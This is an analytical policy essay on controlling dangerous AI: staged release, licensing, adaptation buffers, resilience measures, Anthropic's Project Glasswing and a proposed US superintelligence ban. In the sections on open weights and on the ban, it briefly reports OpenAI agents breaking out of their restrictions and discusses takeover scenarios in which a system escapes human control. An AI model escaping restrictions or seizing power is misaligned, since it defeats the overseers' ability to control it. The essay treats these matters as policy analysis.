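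| Staged release | The developer and the trusted users | Other developers' models, and defenders who are not on the list | Unequal access, and power for whoever writes the list | Weaknesses that defenders can repair, such as software flaws |
| Preparing society | The public bodies and businesses that need protection | Harm that is too fast or too large to absorb | Public money and years of work | Fraud, ordinary cyberattacks and other harms that many people can cause |

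The United States has no general licensing law for AI models, but a 2025 Senate bill would require federal evaluation of systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. According to LegisLetter's summary, *S. 2938*, the bill counts publishing a model's weights as deployment. A developer therefore could not avoid the evaluation by giving the model away, as it can under the White House's voluntary review programme.

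A common test would also reduce the unilateralist's curse among developers required to use it. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can now publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They propose several tiers of openness, with full publication only when there is credible evidence that developers can control the risks.

A Lawfare essay accepts that some government review is probably necessary but gives two reasons to doubt that licensing will make AI much safer. If officials keep the standards vague, approval may depend as much on a company's relations with the government as on the model. A release licence also doesn't cover what developers do with their models internally, which may become one of the most serious risks. Such a licence would not have applied, for example, to the unreleased OpenAI model behind much of the July attack on Hugging Face.

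### The adaptation period

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the adaptation period an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. It begins when people can clearly foresee that AI will have a dangerous ability, which may be some time before any model has it. It ends when the ability is widely available:

length of the buffer = date of wide availability − date of clear forecast.

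Governments can lengthen the buffer by persuading developers to keep the newest models private for a while, which delays its end. They can also start it earlier with better tests, such as trials that measure how much a model helps novices with the steps of making a biological weapon. If a forecast comes four months before the first capable model, and open-weight models catch up six months after that model, defenders have ten months to prepare instead of six.

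Toner opposes trying to stop the spread of dangerous abilities indefinitely. She distinguishes frontier targets, where a government wants to watch or restrict whatever systems are most advanced at the time, from fixed-capability targets, where it wants to keep a particular ability, such as hacking a power grid, away from criminals. With a fixed-capability target, the government has to watch more and more people as the ability gets cheaper.

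She compares this with a world in which bombs needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching mines and enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone who owned enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

#### What a month of delay is worth

Imagine a country with 6,000 hospitals that share a weakness, which a new AI model can exploit. Engineers repair *r* hospitals a month, and criminals obtain an equivalent model after *T* months. By then the engineers have repaired

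*r* × *T* hospitals.

At 300 repairs a month, six months of work would protect 1,800 hospitals and leave 4,200 vulnerable. A rule that delayed the criminals by another three months would protect 900 more. Doubling repairs to 600 a month would protect 1,800 more with no extra delay.

If nobody makes repairs, the delay still spares patients three months of attacks, but afterwards the criminals find all 6,000 hospitals as weak as before. A limit on AI and a repair programme therefore make each other more valuable, and a government that pays for only one wastes part of its money.

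#### Other ways to adapt

Repairs are only one kind of preparation. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) note that AI safety work concentrates on changing what models can do or who can get them. They want more attention to adaptation, and define resilience as a society's capacity to adapt. In their framework, society can avoid a harmful use, defend against the initial harm, or remedy its effects. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* illustrates this framework with spear phishing, in which a fraudster writes a convincing message for a particular victim.

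The effects of the three kinds of measure multiply. If AI would otherwise help fraudsters rob 10,000 people, police might deter a fifth of the attempts, leaving 8,000. Email filters and careful staff might stop 90% of those, leaving 800. If banks then recovered half of the stolen money, the total loss would be 4% of what it would have been without these measures. None of them depends on which model the fraudsters used or where they got it.

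The same calculation is much less reassuring for an engineered virus. Because death cannot be remedied, the other two measures would have to provide nearly all the protection.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. The company chose this staged release itself, two months before the government's order against its later models.

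*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The restriction therefore probably denied attackers something valuable. It may have helped defenders less, since they mainly needed help finding and repairing flaws.

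Open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity, so defenders could expect to have until October or November before one caught up with Mythos Preview. By November, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos Preview's successor, Claude Mythos 5, in AISI's simulated attacks. This suggests that Mythos Preview's lead lasted little longer than usual, even though it was far ahead of the trend.

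The record of repairs is discouraging. The security firm VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public list of flaws that its AI had found. It counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the people who maintain the software, according to Infosecurity Magazine (November 2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The share marked as fixed was

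217 / (217 + 4,866) ≈ 4.3%.

If all of those fixes came in the seven months after April, maintainers completed about 31 a month. At that rate they would need 13 years to deal with the rest.

The count probably makes the programme look worse than it was. Maintainers may have fixed some flaws that the list did not yet show as fixed, and they may have started with the most dangerous ones. Attackers also exploit only a small minority of known flaws. But the count may also overstate how much the programme protected people, because a fix protects only the users who install it, as Epoch AI's Firefox test showed.

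Glasswing used its delay mostly to find flaws, but too few people were available to repair them. Volunteers maintain much of the world's shared software, and they may not even be able to read several hundred reports. For the next such model, funding maintainers and tools that write and test fixes might therefore protect more people than another month of restricted access. Toner's suggestions include a large programme to help power companies and other infrastructure providers rework their security, and plans for economy-wide recovery after a major attack.

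### The case for resilience

Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan call Glasswing important but insufficient in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They think governments should put resilience first. They argue that preventing the spread of AI is "brittle" because it depends on a single chokepoint. If somebody discovers a much cheaper way to train models, the chokepoint disappears, and a society that relied on it has no other protection. Resilience spreads defences among many organisations, so one failure does less damage.

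They support this with the history of the internet. Early worms (programs that copy themselves from computer to computer) caused billions of dollars in damage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Software companies responded by improving browsers and operating systems, paying outsiders to report flaws and learning to distribute fixes faster. Governments did not restrict computers in response. Tools that find flaws far faster than any human have been free for years, and defenders have used them very effectively because they know their own systems best.

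Kapoor and Narayanan also object to the power that restrictions give governments. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on expected rather than demonstrated harm, burdens people not directly responsible for that harm, and bypasses the normal democratic process. The June order against Anthropic had all three features. A licensing law would have only the first two, since Congress would have debated and passed it.

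They fear that mild restrictions will lead to severe ones, because a government that wanted to keep a dangerous ability from spreading would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to hosted models, and perhaps the movement of researchers between countries. They ask supporters of restrictions to say in advance where they would stop. That is a fair question, but not every government would necessarily take the next step. In one of their own examples, a US senator proposed after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing to criminalise putting any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The law that Congress eventually passed applies only to people who knowingly help a crime.

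Kapoor and Narayanan accept some limits. They regard American chip controls as a modest intervention, and think that voluntary tests before release could give defenders useful time. Toner also favours some delay, and says that many people who speak of preventing the spread of AI tell her, when pressed, that they want a delay of a year or two. So the practical disagreement is about how many resources to put into delay and how long to keep it up.

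### When attacks outpace defences

Resilience is weakest when attackers can use a new ability faster than defenders can prepare for it. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that organisations adopt new technology slowly and that attackers do not have to wait for them. If criminals obtain a model six months after it first appears, and a hospital takes two years to replace its old computers, the hospital is exposed for 18 months. As Toner warns, somebody might also find a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, and the buffer would then end without notice.

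Society can usually survive a period of exposure to cyberattacks and rebuild afterwards, but an engineered virus could kill millions of people in the same period. The first Covid-19 vaccines won approval in record time, about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. Nobody can start work on a vaccine for a virus that does not yet exist, so even a long adaptation period would not solve this problem unless governments used it to develop defences that work against many different viruses.

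Toner suggests defences such as stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks and developing antiviral drugs that work against whole families of viruses. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a biological attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. They propose, for example, that suppliers of synthetic DNA screen orders and that trusted experts look for gaps in the screening.

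Screening DNA orders is itself a chokepoint. It works only if nearly every supplier takes part, and it would fail if attackers could make the DNA themselves. So resilience against biological weapons also needs control, but over companies that sell a physical product. A government can inspect these companies far more easily than it can search for copied weights.

The other weakness of preparing society is political, since it takes legislation, money and cooperation among thousands of hospitals, schools, utilities and local governments. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US federal government is not known for its competence at this, and they think it explains why ministers and presidents prefer to restrict a few AI companies. That excuse has some merit while the preparations exist only on paper, because a government that has not prepared has little protection, even if preparing would have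 been the better policy.

### Are open-weight models the immediate problem?

*Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues against spending political effort on banning open-weight models now. It considers the danger of an AI takeover, in which a system escapes human control and seizes power. Nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably share human goals, so large companies' models are no safer than open-weight ones. If the companies do solve this problem, their models will be about six months ahead of any dangerous open-weight model. People could use the companies' models to get warning of the danger and prepare for it, and those models would probably keep their advantage afterwards.

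This is a good reason to look first at the frontier developers, since they are likely to build the first system with a new and dangerous ability. But the argument holds only if the leading models are trustworthy and somebody acts on their warnings, and Glasswing suggests that the second condition may not be met.

The argument is also much weaker for deliberate misuse. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay about open models, argues that many of these models come with few safeguards and that users can remove those by fine-tuning. A hosted model might therefore cause no disaster for six months because its provider blocks dangerous requests, while an equally capable open-weight model could cause one in its first week. The six months are useful for studying the model's abilities, but they do not show that those abilities are harmless.

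### The case for never building some systems

If the first uncontrollable system is likely to come from a frontier developer, the safest course may be to stop anyone from building it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill for this purpose, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. It has not become law. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions of superintelligence. The first is a system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second is a system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

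The bill would permanently ban both kinds. It would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, developers would have to submit plans before starting work and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Individuals who broke the ban could face 20 years in prison, and companies could be forced to dissolve.

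The sponsors' main argument is that companies are already losing control of their systems. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* notes that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had broken out of their restrictions in July. It also accuses Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic of doing nothing meaningful to keep their promises to halt or delay development if their models outgrew their safeguards. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who support the bill, one of whom thinks an "existential catastrophe" is the most likely result of the current course.

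Preparation helps little against this danger. Toner, who relies on adaptation to deal with misuse, says she is much less hopeful that it would work against machines more capable than people, because humanity has no experience with them. A release licence or a staged release would also come too late if the system escaped during training or internal use. Of the four policies, only a training ban would apply early enough.

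A ban on training frontier models could also work at first, because only a handful of companies could come close to violating it. The American ones have large assets, visible data centres and thousands of employees who might report a secret project. If a company expected officials to find out, the threat of forced dissolution would outweigh almost any gain from breaking the law.

A ban can discourage people even if some violate it. The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention on a large scale, but *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* argues that the treaty still mattered. Hardly any state has since claimed to have such weapons, and scientists could not admit to working on them, which probably reduced the weapons' effect on world affairs. A ban on superintelligence might similarly drive away investors and researchers. The comparison has limits, because biological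 weapons never offered the enormous profits that companies expect from advanced AI.

### What a ban would cost to enforce

The bill would apply to existing AI systems as well as future ones. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), it forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "precursor" trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The six traits include the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. The sponsors have said that today's models can do both, so by their own account the bill would outlaw leading products already on sale.

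The ban on possession would be especially hard to enforce. If officials decided that Kimi K3.1 Pro had one of the traits, everyone in the United States with a private copy would be breaking the law. The sponsors could largely avoid this problem by limiting the ban to training and to companies above a certain size.

Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that a similar plan from Representative Ro Khanna, the Human Control Over AI Act, would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. A narrower bill would leave most existing uses alone, but it would have to distinguish clearly between AI that improves AI and AI that helps an engineer write code. Reason notes that the original bill never defines recursive self-improvement.

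Falling costs would make any permanent training ban harder to enforce. Suppose that a forbidden system takes 100,000 chips to train today, and that better algorithms cut the requirement to a third each year, the rate that Rahman uses. After *t* years, a developer needs

100,000 / 3<sup>*t*</sup> chips.

That is about 410 chips after five years and 15 after eight. Officials could monitor every data centre with 100,000 chips without affecting anyone else. They would have to inspect universities, small companies and some private homes to find every group of 15 chips, and faster chips would lower that number further. Toner notes that some people in AI safety have argued for totalitarian surveillance as a long-term answer to dangerous technology. A permanent ban does not require such surveillance at the start, but its supporters should explain how they would enforce it after eight years.

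American law would not bind foreign developers either. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements. To critics who want an agreement first, Casar replies that no other industry sets its own limits according to its tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for regulating American companies, but a ban confined to them would not necessarily prevent superintelligence, because a Chinese company could continue, though perhaps more slowly without new American models to distil.

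#### Who holds the power

Every form of control gives somebody power over a technology that others want. Under staged release, a company or government decides which hospitals and countries can protect themselves first. Under licensing, a president could delay a critic's product. Brookings warns of an "overconcentration of power" if a few closed-model companies dominate American AI, since they could also shape the rules to keep out newcomers. A ban on all advanced development would stop those companies from pulling further ahead, but it would also protect their lead over new competitors.

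Legislators can reduce these dangers with procedural protections like those Vagle recommends for licensing, and with a broad list of trusted users. They can also make the most intrusive powers expire unless Congress renews them. Such protections slow officials down, which is a drawback when a model's lead may last only six months.

A temporary pause would need less surveillance than a permanent ban, because it would end before training became cheap. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has called for a federal AI agency since 2023, opposes a permanent, unilateral ban but thinks a pause may be necessary, perhaps for some years, until people know better how to regulate and control advanced AI. As with Glasswing, the value of a pause would depend on how people used the time. If researchers found reliable methods of control,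 the pause could prevent a catastrophe. Otherwise, companies would resume building the same systems with the same faults.
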